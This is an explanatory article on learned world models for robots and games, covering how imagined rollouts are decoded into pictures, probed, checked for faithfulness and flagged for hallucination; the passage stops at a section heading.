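# Explaining learned world models: imagined futures, feature attribution and forecast uncertainty

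## What a learned world model predicts and what an explanation must answer

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to actions. Engineers train it on recordings (camera images, joint positions, motor commands) and then use its predictions to evaluate actions before carrying them out. For example, when a robot arm has to push a block to a mark on a table, the model can predict where the block will end up if the arm pushes from the left, pushes harder, or clips a corner. Some of these predictions will be wrong, and a wrong one can look as convincing as a right one, so anyone who acts on them needs a way to inspect them.

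Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace world models to Jürgen Schmidhuber's early design for a control system with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The current usage dates to 2018, when David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that a network could learn a compressed description of an environment without supervision, and that an agent could then learn to act entirely inside simulations the network generated.

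Today's models are much larger, and they differ in what they output. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* turns text and image prompts into photorealistic scenes that a user can explore in real time. Google announced it in late October 2026, and *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was opened only to selected testers. A week later, NVIDIA (2026) published open Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that one of them predicts camera frames from 59 joint values of a robot. The model in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) outputs only numerical features of the future scene, not images. It has 8 billion parameters and learned from recordings of 12 kinds of robot.

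### The parts of a world model

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, applied to more than 150 tasks with one set of settings, has all the usual parts. Six equations define its world model:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) &&\quad \text{(sequence model)}\\
z_t &\sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) &&\quad \text{(encoder)}\\
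\hat z_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t) &&\quad \text{(dynamics predictor)}\\
\hat r_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t) &&\quad \text{(reward predictor)}\\
\hat c_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t) &&\quad \text{(continue predictor)}\\
\hat x_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t) &&\quad \text{(decoder)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The subscript $t$ counts time steps. The sensory input is $x_t$, here a camera image, and the action is $a_t$. The memory $h_t$ carries information forward from earlier steps, and $z_t$ describes the present scene. The reward is $r_t$, and $c_t$ is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it has ended. A hat marks a prediction, and $\phi$ stands for all the weights that training adjusts. The function $f$ always gives the same output for the same inputs. The sign $\sim$ means that the value is drawn at random from a probability distribution. The distribution that takes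 in the current image is written $q$, and the ones that make predictions are written $p$. The vertical bar reads "given".

Suppose the arm has just pushed the block two centimetres to the right. The sequence model combines the old memory, the old description and that push into a new memory $h_t$. The dynamics predictor uses only $h_t$ to produce a guess $\hat z_t$ about the scene before the new image arrives. The encoder then combines the new image with $h_t$ to produce $z_t$. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent state, a vector that summarises the situation. The other three parts take the latent state as input. The reward predictor might output a value near 1 when the block lies on the mark, and the continue predictor might output 0 when the block has fallen off the table. The decoder turns the latent state back into a picture.

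The encoder has no images of future steps, so the guess $\hat z_t$ replaces $z_t$. The software feeds this guess and the next action into the sequence model, obtains the next memory and the next guess, and repeats. The result is a rollout, or imagined future, and its horizon is the number of steps. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) usefully reserves "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment. In one rollout, Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five images from an unseen video, plus the full list of actions, and had it predict the next 45 frames.

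Training makes it workable to substitute $\hat z_t$ for $z_t$. One term in the training objective pulls the dynamics predictor's distribution toward the encoder's. Another, with a tenth of that term's weight, pulls the encoder toward descriptions that are easier to predict. A third requires the latent state to hold enough information to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The second term may lead the encoder to leave things out, since this is an easy way to make the future predictable. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch off the first two terms once the two distributions differ by less than 1 nat, about 1.44 bits. Forecasts cannot take into account anything the latent state omits, such as a chip in the block's corner.

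### Models that predict features and have no decoder

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, the family that *H-JEPA* (2026) extends, predict latent targets directly and have neither a decoder nor a reward predictor. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built one for a table-top robot arm. They froze an encoder already trained on over a million hours of internet video and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The encoder turns each frame into a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,408 numbers per patch, about 360,000 in all. The predictor takes that grid, the gripper's position and an action, and outputs a grid for the next frame. Training compares this output with the encoder's grid for the real next frame, not with the frame's pixels.

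Predicting features instead of pixels is useful because much of any image is both unpredictable and irrelevant. A model that must draw every pixel has to place each leaf on a tree, whereas a feature predictor can ignore the leaves and follow the moving object. However, its forecasts are harder to inspect. DreamerV3 has a decoder that was trained alongside its dynamics, while V-JEPA 2-AC gives an observer only 360,000 numbers that nobody can read. A smaller latent state is hardly more legible. The planner for moving cubes in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses 192 numbers, and a person cannot read the cube's position from them either. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate decoder for RoboJEPA purely for viewing, and their planner never uses its pictures.

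### Two uses of a rollout

DreamerV3 uses rollouts to train a policy, the rule that chooses an action in each state. Starting from recorded situations, the policy acts inside the world model for up to 16 imagined steps, and training shifts it toward actions that led to high predicted reward. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come after the rollout ends. Hafner and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away still counts at about 95% of its full value, and much of what shapes the policy is reward that the rollout doesn't show. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents a successor, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded data alone, practising only inside its world model.

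V-JEPA 2-AC uses rollouts at the moment of decision. An operator supplies a picture of the goal, such as the block on its mark, and a planner looks for the actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to it. Formally it minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $\hat a_{1:T}$ is a candidate sequence of $T$ actions, $s_k$ the gripper's current position, orientation and opening, $z_k$ the features of the current image, $P$ the features that the model predicts after those actions, and $z_g$ the features of the goal picture. The double bars with subscript 1 add up the absolute differences. The planner draws many candidates at random, keeps the best, draws new ones around them, and repeats. The robot executes only the first action of the winning plan, takes a new picture, and the search begins again.

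Speed is a large part of the appeal. Assran and colleagues report that planning each action took 16 seconds with the feature model V-JEPA 2-AC and 4 minutes with an earlier Cosmos video model. V-JEPA 2-AC also evaluated ten times as many candidate actions, so it was roughly 150 times faster per forecast. It picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials, while the video model never did, but both succeeded in only 20% of trials at grasping a box. These results come from just ten trials per task, and both planners looked only one action ahead.

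A forecast can be right about nearly everything in view and still be wrong about the block on the table. RoboJEPA tested a very similar case, a simulated pushing task in which the arm starts and finishes in the same pose, so only the object's position distinguishes the goal picture from the starting one. No version of the model succeeded until training compute reached about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, even though any movement of the object toward its target counted as success. Well before that point, smaller models had learned to predict where the arm would go.

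Both uses depend on rollouts, in which each step after the first starts from the previous prediction, including any error in it. In ordinary one-step training, the model receives the true state each time, so errors don't carry over. Suppose the first step of a rollout puts the block three millimetres too far left. In the second step, the predicted gripper meets the block off-centre, and the predicted block turns where the real one would slide straight. By the fifth step, the predicted gripper may no longer be touching the block. By then the model is also working from states unlike those in its training data, so it has less data to support its predictions. Errors can also disappear during a rollout. If the block slides into a corner, many different pushes leave it in the same place, so early errors no longer matter. How fast errors grow depends on how strongly the dynamics amplify small differences.

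Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2-AC becomes less accurate as rollouts lengthen. Zholus and colleagues tried to reduce this loss of accuracy by training RoboJEPA on its own outputs. When they trained with two-step rollouts, smaller models often beat larger ones at reaching around an obstacle. When they used ten-step rollouts in the last phase of training, prediction error dropped and performance rose with compute, as expected. They also raised the image resolution at the same time, so the longer rollouts may not explain all of the improvement.

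### Explaining the forecast and explaining the action

After training, DreamerV3's policy picks actions without looking ahead, so when the arm pushes the block, a rollout is not the reason for the push. A rollout generated afterwards shows what the world model predicts would follow. An explanation of why the policy chose the push has to address the policy network, which is separate from the world model.

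The same gap exists in some world-action models, the term *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) uses for models that couple generating actions with predicting future visual states. In *La-JEPA* (2026), the part that produces actions reads features of the current camera images and never the predicted future ones. Learning to predict shaped those current features during training, but explaining the predicted future would still not explain the action. With a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC's, the forecast is part of the cause, since the arm's movement was selected because its predicted outcome scored better than the others. The choice also depends on which candidates the search sampled and how it measures distance to the goal.

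In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) point out that an ordinary world model can predict what would have happened if a robot arm had pushed from the right, but cannot explain why the arm did not do so. To explain this, they train a second model that runs backwards in time and generates the earlier scene in which the policy would have chosen to push from the right.

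### Three questions about a forecast

Leaving the policy aside, an explanation of a forecast must cover what future the model predicts, which inputs make it predict that, and how wrong the prediction may be.

To find out what the model predicts, we have to turn the latent state into something a person can read, usually a picture. The standard for this picture is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. If the latent state places the block at the table's edge but the decoder draws it on the mark, the picture is unfaithful, however realistic it looks. Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, so a faithful picture of a wrong forecast is still a good explanation, and probably the most useful kind.

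Attribution addresses the question about inputs by scoring how much each input contributes to the prediction. The forecast that the block will reach the mark might depend on the contact between gripper and block, on a shadow that happened to accompany successful pushes in the training data, or hardly at all on the action. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) identifies this last case as one of three types of hallucination. The decoded video could be identical in all three cases. Attribution scores must also be faithful, since a heat map centred on the gripper looks sensible whether or not the model uses the gripper.

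How wrong a forecast may be depends on two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and more data would not remove it. On a rough table, for example, the same push sends the block to a slightly different spot every time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned, and more data could reduce it. A model trained only on wooden blocks has little basis for predicting how a steel one will move, and training on a few hundred pushes of steel blocks would help. The random draws in DreamerV3's equations produce a spread of futures, but that spread reflects the randomness the model has learned to predict, so it can be narrow and wrong for the steel block. RoboJEPA produces a single prediction instead of a spread. Researchers have proposed a probabilistic JEPA, but according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the evidence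 for it so far consists of theory and toy experiments.

When a model states its uncertainty, someone has to check it against what happens. Coverage is the share of true outcomes that fall inside the predicted range. If the block stops inside the range in 72 of 100 pushes, coverage is 72%. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, so if the model had called those ranges 90% ranges, it was overconfident. High coverage alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because a range as wide as the table contains every outcome in which the block stays on the table. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, regardless of the size of the numbers, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match. An uncertainty score that puts fifty pushes in the same order as their actual errors has a rank correlation of 1, even if every score is ten times too small. Such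 a score can identify the riskiest push, but it can't be used to set a safe distance from the table's edge.

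## Turning imagined states into pictures

An engineer can see what a world model predicts by giving it the opening images of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, then running it forward with no further images. A decoder turns each predicted latent state into a picture, which the engineer compares with the recorded frame from the same moment. The actions must be ones the robot carried out, in reality or in a simulator, because otherwise there is no outcome to compare with. *LeWAM* (2026) is a typical example. Its rollouts cover 10.4 seconds at 2.5 predictions a second, so the last picture comes after about 25 steps without a real image.

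If a model draws its predictions at random, one rollout shows only one of the futures it could predict. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced a model called IRIS and showed four of its rollouts in the video game KungFuMaster, all from one starting frame that contained only the player. The types and numbers of opponents differed between rollouts. A mismatch with the real opponents would not count against IRIS, because the starting frame gave no information about them. Whether the rollouts follow the game's rules is a fairer test, and IRIS reproduced one of those rules when an opponent disappeared after the player hit it.

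### Decoders trained with the model and decoders trained afterwards

DreamerV3's decoder is trained with the rest of the model, so errors in the reconstructed image also adjust the encoder. In IRIS, an image autoencoder turns each frame into a short list of tokens and a dynamics model predicts the next tokens, so each prediction already encodes an image.

JEPAs have no decoder, so researchers add one after training. They freeze the world model, run real frames through its encoder, and train a decoder to reconstruct each frame from its latent state. *H-JEPA* does this with a small decoder that works from a single latent vector, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does it for the features of V-JEPA 2. Training the decoder doesn't change the world model or its forecasts.

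The accuracy of a decoded picture depends partly on the decoder. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained decoders for two frozen models and redrew the same held-out frame at several points during decoder training. The pictures became steadily more accurate while the latent state stayed the same, so the early blur came from the decoder.

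The same latent state can also produce different pictures depending on how the decoder was trained. Suppose a predicted state doesn't specify where on the table a block is. A decoder trained to minimise squared pixel error does best by drawing the average of the possible scenes, which turns the block into a faint smear. One trained to minimise absolute error does best by drawing the median colour at each pixel. If the block covers each spot in fewer than half of the possible scenes, the median is bare table everywhere and the block vanishes. A generative decoder, which draws one plausible image at random, shows a crisp block in one of the possible places.

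RoboJEPA's decoder is generative and adds detail by design. The model's features describe only one frame in four, and the decoder generates the three in between, so Zholus and colleagues can run the world model at 5 predictions a second and watch the result at 20 frames a second. The motion looks smooth, but if the gripper touches the block for less than a fifth of a second, the decoder largely determines whether the contact appears.

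Decoders can also leave out detail that the latent state holds. Pixel error depends on an object's area and contrast, so leaving out a small screw on the table barely raises the error, and the decoder may never learn to draw it. A still picture also doesn't show speed, so two latent states that differ only in how fast the block is sliding should decode to the same image, although they lead to different futures.

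In most of this work the pictures are only for people, but *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose a robot's actions. The system rolls out several short action sequences in a latent world model and decodes the results. A second network scores the pictures for progress on the task, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence. Scores for imagined clips correlated with scores for the matching real clips at 0.66, and the method raised success on unfamiliar objects from 23.75% to 66.25%. A decoder error can therefore change what the robot does. But an operator who looks at the decoded frames sees exactly what the scoring network received, so they are much better evidence about the choice than pictures from a decoder that plays no part in choosing the action.

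### Separating the decoder's errors from the model's

When a decoded forecast differs from the real frame, the error may come from the forecast or the decoder. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) separate the two with an extra row of pictures. They used LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA that compresses each frame into 192 numbers, and trained decoders for two simulated tasks. In TwoRooms an agent must go through a doorway, and in PushT it pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The top row of their figures shows the real frames, the extra middle row shows those frames encoded and decoded without forecasting, and the bottom row shows the decoded forecast.

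A difference between a real frame and its re-encoded version must come from the encoder or the decoder, since no forecast is involved. Bansal and colleagues attribute it to the decoder alone, which is too strong, because the encoder may also have dropped a detail, such as the chip in the block's corner. The difference between the re-encoded and imagined rows is mostly forecast error, but the decoder may add to it. It was trained only on the latent states of real frames, so it may garble a predicted state that resembles none of them.

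Two measures put numbers on these differences. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here $L$ is the range of pixel values. The unit is the decibel (dB), and every 10 dB means a tenfold smaller error. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows $x$ and $y$ at the same place in the two images:

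$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the windows' mean brightness, the $\sigma^2$ terms are their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable in regions with little variation. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

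Both measures can be high when the background is right and the block is missing, so they need a baseline. One baseline uses the average of all the frames in the dataset as every prediction. A decoder that barely beats this average image has learned little about individual frames. Another baseline, which repeats the last real frame, tests the forecast, since a model that can't beat it has predicted no useful motion.

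### What the decoded pictures can support

LePlanner's TwoRooms decoder reconstructs images from held-out episodes almost perfectly, with a PSNR of 54.8 dB and an SSIM of 0.9991. Its MSE is 324 times lower than that of the average image. This baseline is informative because the average image would already score about 27 dB with pixel values from 0 to 1.

So when a TwoRooms forecast looks wrong, the error almost certainly comes from the world model. In one rollout, the latent prediction error was 0.101 after the first block of actions and about 1.85 from the second block on, although the later blocks were incomplete and the comparison is rough. The pictures show the imagined agent stuck against the wall while the real agent goes through the doorway. Bansal and colleagues attribute the failure to a smooth predictor crossing walls when it should not, but their pictures show the opposite, so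 the cause is still unknown.

The PushT decoder is much weaker. On 256 fresh frames, its MSE was only 3.7 times lower than the average image's (roughly 29 dB against 23 dB). An earlier test gave a ratio of 7.1, probably because it split the data by frame and so tested the decoder on near-copies of its training frames. Even the re-encoded PushT frames are blurry, so blur in a forecast is no evidence about the world model. Bansal and colleagues used these pictures only to check the block's position and angle, which stayed close to the real ones across all five blocks of actions.

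Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added a second predictor to LeWM that forecasts intermediate goals several steps ahead. They decoded both the true and predicted latent states of each future frame. Images decoded from true states had a PSNR of 36.89 dB and an SSIM of 0.9913, compared with 33.08 dB and 0.9834 for predicted states. The 3.8 dB drop corresponds to a squared error about 2.4 times as large for the predicted states.

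This comparison probably understates the forecast error. Caselli and colleagues trained their decoder first on true latent states and then on predicted ones too, always with the real future frame as the target. This rewards the decoder for drawing the real frame even when the predicted state is somewhat off, so it partly corrects the forecasts it is supposed to display. They also give no average-image baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the 33 dB comes from the background.

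The same decoder drew the intermediate goals their planner chose as diffuse shapes with no clear position. The decoder had not trained on states like these, so the blur alone is weak evidence for the diagnosis. But the error measured in latent space also supports it. The first predicted goal had an error of 0.347 when the planner chose the actions and 0.081 when the actions came from recorded data.

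In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) fitted a decoder to a different model that is also named LeWAM. They had put distractors into the training scenes to test whether the latent state would leave them out. In PushT, the distractors were a moving dot and a sliding bar. In Lift, where an arm picks up a cube, they were two grey boxes that wobble without affecting anything else. The researchers froze the trained model before fitting the decoder, then gave the model three real frames and decoded its next five predictions.

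In PushT, the T-shaped block was in the right place but its rotation was blurry. The decoded real frames had the same blur, so forecasting did not cause it. The distractors were almost completely missing from the predictions. In Lift, the grey boxes were missing or in the wrong place, and Hegde and colleagues believe the decoder hallucinated the misplaced ones.

They also used linear probes, which are linear regressions that predict a quantity such as an object's position from the latent state. A probe's $R^2$ is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. For the positions of the boxes in Lift, $R^2$ was 0.00 with LeWAM and 0.86 with a model whose latent states came from image reconstruction. This fits their explanation. The boxes are in every training scene, so a decoder can learn to draw them without receiving any information about their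 positions. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the latent state might encode the positions in a nonlinear form that the decoder can use but a linear probe can't.

Training with a decoder didn't guarantee that a model kept information about the boxes, either. Hegde and colleagues ran the same probes on a Dreamer model, which learns by reconstructing images. It scored 0.81 for the boxes in Lift but only 0.01 in a similar task with a can, so pictures from a jointly trained decoder need the same controls as pictures from any other decoder.

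The boxes missing from the forecast have no effect on the task, so leaving them out doesn't make planning worse. But someone checking the forecast for possible collisions would see a clear table where there is a box.

### A definition of a faithful latent world model

Comparing pictures covers a few episodes and only what is visible. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, instead define what a correct latent model would be. Let $s$ be the true state of the environment, $a$ an action, $f$ the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the learned dynamics. Let $r$ be the map from a true state to its latent state, which consists of observing the scene and encoding the observation. The model is faithful if

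$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a,$$

and if $r(s) \neq r(s')$ whenever $s \neq s'$.

The first condition requires that encoding the scene and letting the model predict the push gives the same latent state as pushing the real block and encoding the result. The second requires distinct situations to have distinct latent states. This rules out a model that encodes every scene identically, which would meet the first condition but be useless. "Faithful" here describes how well a model matches its environment, whereas a faithful explanation matches the model.

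To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency (LRC). They run the model forward $H$ steps in many episodes, encode what really happened, and compare. Their formula, which weights each latent coordinate by its variance, simplifies to

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2},$$

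where $z_{e,H}$ is the encoded outcome in episode $e$, $\hat z_{e,H}$ the prediction, and $\bar z_H$ the average outcome over all episodes. A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon. Predicting the average outcome every time scores 0%, and a model can do worse than that. For the second condition they train probes to recover the true state from the latent state. Success supports the condition without proving it.

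They then deliberately violated the definition in three ways on CartPole, a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. A planner used the true simulator, and they added increasing noise to either the dynamics or the encoder.

| What they changed | Reading the true state from the latent state | LRC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the dynamics; the latent state is the true state | Perfect throughout | Falls | Falls with LRC |
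| Noise in the dynamics; the latent state is a scrambled but reversible version of the true state | Poor for linear probes even without noise, perfect for nonlinear ones | Falls | Falls with LRC |
| Noise in the encoder; the dynamics are exact | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

A check of only the current observation's encoding cannot detect noisy dynamics. The pictures decoded from re-encoded observations would be flawless while those decoded from imagined states went wrong. If the encoder is noisy, small errors at the start grow over the rollout. The planner can still do well, perhaps because it starts again from a new observation at every decision.

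Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested DreamerV3, LeWM and TD-MPC2 on CartPole and two other simple control tasks. TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards and has no decoder. None of the three models solved a task by modelling its dynamics faithfully. Controllers trained with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards although the models' rollouts had very low LRC. On CartPole images, TD-MPC2's LRC after ten steps was 29.6%. LeWM reached 96.7%, but its planner failed the task, which is a problem with using forecasts rather than reading them.

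Part of the trouble was velocity. The probes recovered positions well from most models, but velocities less well. When LeWM and TD-MPC2 received one frame at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, so the latent state held essentially no usable information about velocity. A decoder could still have drawn the cart and pole correctly from such a state. Supplying the true velocities at the start raised TD-MPC2's LRC with three frames from 29.6% to 80.8%.

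The second condition is very strict. LeWAM violates it if it gives the same latent state to two scenes that differ only in the position of a grey box, which is roughly what Hegde and colleagues wanted it to do. A model that sensibly ignores the leaves on a tree is also unfaithful by this standard. The definition suits someone who wants one model for every possible task in an environment. For a single task, the model would only need to preserve the parts of the state that affect that task. The definition also assumes deterministic dynamics, so it would need changes for a rough table where the same push has different outcomes.

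### Checking the latent state without pictures

Linear probes read a model's internal states directly, so their results don't depend on how the decoder draws a picture. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026), Zhang applied them to IRIS and to DIAMOND, which generates each new frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Both models had learned to simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. The probes could read object positions and scores from both models' internal states. Using small neural networks instead improved $R^2$ by at most 0.06, so the states encode this information in a nearly linear form.

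A probe can find information that the model never uses. For example, the latent state might encode a shadow that reveals the block's position, even if the dynamics don't use the shadow. To test for this, Zhang shifted the hidden states along the directions that the probes had found. The predictions changed along with the shifts, and the correlation was above 0.95. This is stronger evidence than a picture or a probe alone, because it links the quantity the probe reads to the forecast. The predictions could still have changed by the wrong amount despite the high correlation. The result also comes from two simple games, so it may not hold for a scene as complex as a cluttered table.

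Probes also permit the same control as the row of re-encoded frames. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) fits a readout $D$ from latent states to physical quantities, using only real observations, and then freezes it. It applies $D$ to the encoded next observation and to the predicted next latent state, and compares both with the true state $s_{t+1}$:

$$
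\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{repr}} &= d\big(D(\text{enc}(o_{t+1})),\, s_{t+1}\big)\\
E_{\text{pred}} &= d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big)\\
E_{\text{excess}} &= E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the real next observation and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted latent state. The distance $d$ is the squared error in each quantity divided by that quantity's variance, averaged over the quantities. If the readout has an error of 0.02 on the real next observation and 0.05 on the predicted state, about 0.03 of the latter error comes from forecasting. This estimate is approximate because the readout, like a picture decoder, may do worse on predicted states unlike any it was trained on.

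All of this requires knowing the true state. A simulator provides it directly, but on a real table someone has to measure where the block is. Probes are also limited to the quantities someone chose to measure, whereas a decoded picture may show a second block that nobody was looking for.

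## Finding invented content in an imagined future

A decoded rollout can show the block resting on its mark when the real push would knock it off the table, and the error may not be visible in the picture. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang sort such hallucinations by the part of the model where they start. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and kept the other 10 for testing. Every task came with its simulator and a record of the true actions, so they could compare any forecast with the real outcome.

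### Three types of hallucination and a test for each

Perceptual hallucination occurs before any forecasting, when the encoder and decoder turn an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one. In one example, the reconstruction of a new maze has the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data, so every later prediction concerns the wrong maze. The test is to encode and decode real frames, then measure the PSNR of the reconstructions against the originals. Hansen and Wang report an average of 38.3 dB on ten tasks from the training set and 17.3 dB on the ten unseen tasks, which means the squared error is roughly 120 times larger on the unseen tasks.

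In action-marginalised hallucination, the forecast hardly depends on the action. The arm pushes left or right, and the predicted block ends up in the same place. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions within a batch, so that each scene is paired with actions from a different recording, and compute

$$
\text{action-shuffle ratio} = \frac{\text{one-step error with shuffled actions}}{\text{one-step error with the true actions}}.
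$$

They count the actions as ignored when the ratio is below 1.1, meaning that wrong actions raise the error by less than 10%. The ratio can also be low for a model that does use the actions, either because all the pushes in the batch are nearly identical, so shuffling them changes little, or because no action has much effect in some states.

Scene-diverging hallucination appears over several steps, when a rollout drifts into events that the environment doesn't allow. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point. The test is whether the rollout beats the repeated-frame baseline:

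$$
\Delta\mathrm{PSNR} = \mathrm{PSNR}(\text{rollout}) - \mathrm{PSNR}(\text{last frame repeated})
$$

A scene counts as divergent when this difference is zero or negative. Small objects barely affect pixel error, so a rollout in which the Pong ball teleports may still have a lower error than the repeated frame. A model that slightly blurs a motionless background can have a higher error than the repeated frame, even though it invented nothing.

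### Warning signals that work without the real outcome

All of these tests need the real frames, so they can check a model before use but can't raise an alarm during a rollout. For that, Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need only the model itself. Their model produces each new latent state by starting from random noise and removing the noise in $K$ substeps. At every substep $k$ it makes a fresh estimate $\hat x^{(k)}$ of the finished state. The signals are

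$$
\begin{aligned}
u_r &= \lVert \hat z - \mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(\hat z)) \rVert &&\text{(round-trip residual)}\\
u_f &= \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=K/2+1}^{K} \lVert \hat x^{(k)} - \hat x^{(k-1)} \rVert &&\text{(flow instability)}\\
u_s &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat z^{(i)} - \bar z \rVert^2 &&\text{(inter-seed variance)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\hat z$ is the predicted latent state, $\hat z^{(1)}, \dots, \hat z^{(N)}$ are predictions for the same past and action from $N$ different draws of starting noise, and $\bar z$ is the average of those predictions. Hansen and Wang define $u_f$ and $u_s$ in words, and these formulas are a direct translation.

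The round-trip residual decodes the predicted state into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how much the result differs from the original state. It targets perceptual hallucination, since a corrupted scene is expected to change in the process. Flow instability measures how much the estimate changes during the second half of noise removal. The estimate should settle early if the past frames and the action clearly determine the next state. Inter-seed variance is high where different noise leads to different futures, so it targets scene divergence.

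The round-trip residual is meant to detect when the encoder replaces a new maze with a familiar one, but it could miss a complete replacement. The latent state would then describe the familiar maze, and a picture of that maze should re-encode almost perfectly. In practice the replacement seems to be incomplete, since the average residual (after the correction below) was 3.86 on the unseen tasks and 1.33 on the seen ones.

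Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals even when the forecast is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by the typical amount of change in the scene:

$$
u^{\text{norm}} = \frac{u}{m}
$$

where $m$ is the root-mean-square change in the latent state from one step to the next, averaged over the task. During live data collection they use a running estimate of $m$ instead.

### How well the signals predict failure

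Hansen and Wang tested the corrected signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the 200 training tasks. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with ΔPSNR, so rollouts with higher warning scores tended to be worse. They also used AUROC to measure how well the signals identified tasks where the model ignored actions or the scene diverged. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen non-failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

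| Predictor | Action ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, corrected | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, corrected | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, corrected | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion $m$ alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Number of frames in the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

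Scene motion alone does almost as well as the best signal at identifying divergent scenes, and better than the round-trip residual. This is probably because the label depends on motion. When little moves, repeating the last frame is nearly correct, and even a good rollout can do worse. The signals outperform scene motion by 0.07 to 0.08 at identifying ignored actions, which is better evidence that they carry information about the model.

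Hansen and Wang treat the agreement between three different mechanisms as evidence that the underlying signal is real. But all three corrected signals are divided by $m$, and quantities divided by the same number tend to rise and fall together. Comparing rollouts within groups of scenes that move by similar amounts would show how much agreement remains.

A public coding benchmark gives a rough outside check. RSI-Bench's *Label-Free Hallucination Prediction for a Pretrained World Model* uses the same world model and lists a rank correlation of 0.571 for inter-seed variance with two seeds, on 300 hidden sequences from 12 tasks. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.80 because the benchmark seems to measure degradation relative to the model's own reconstructions rather than a repeated frame. Combining several signals raised the correlation to about 0.85. On the benchmark's visible sequences,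 one entry reached 0.69 by measuring only the motion in the eight opening frames, without running the world model.

### Whether missing data is the cause

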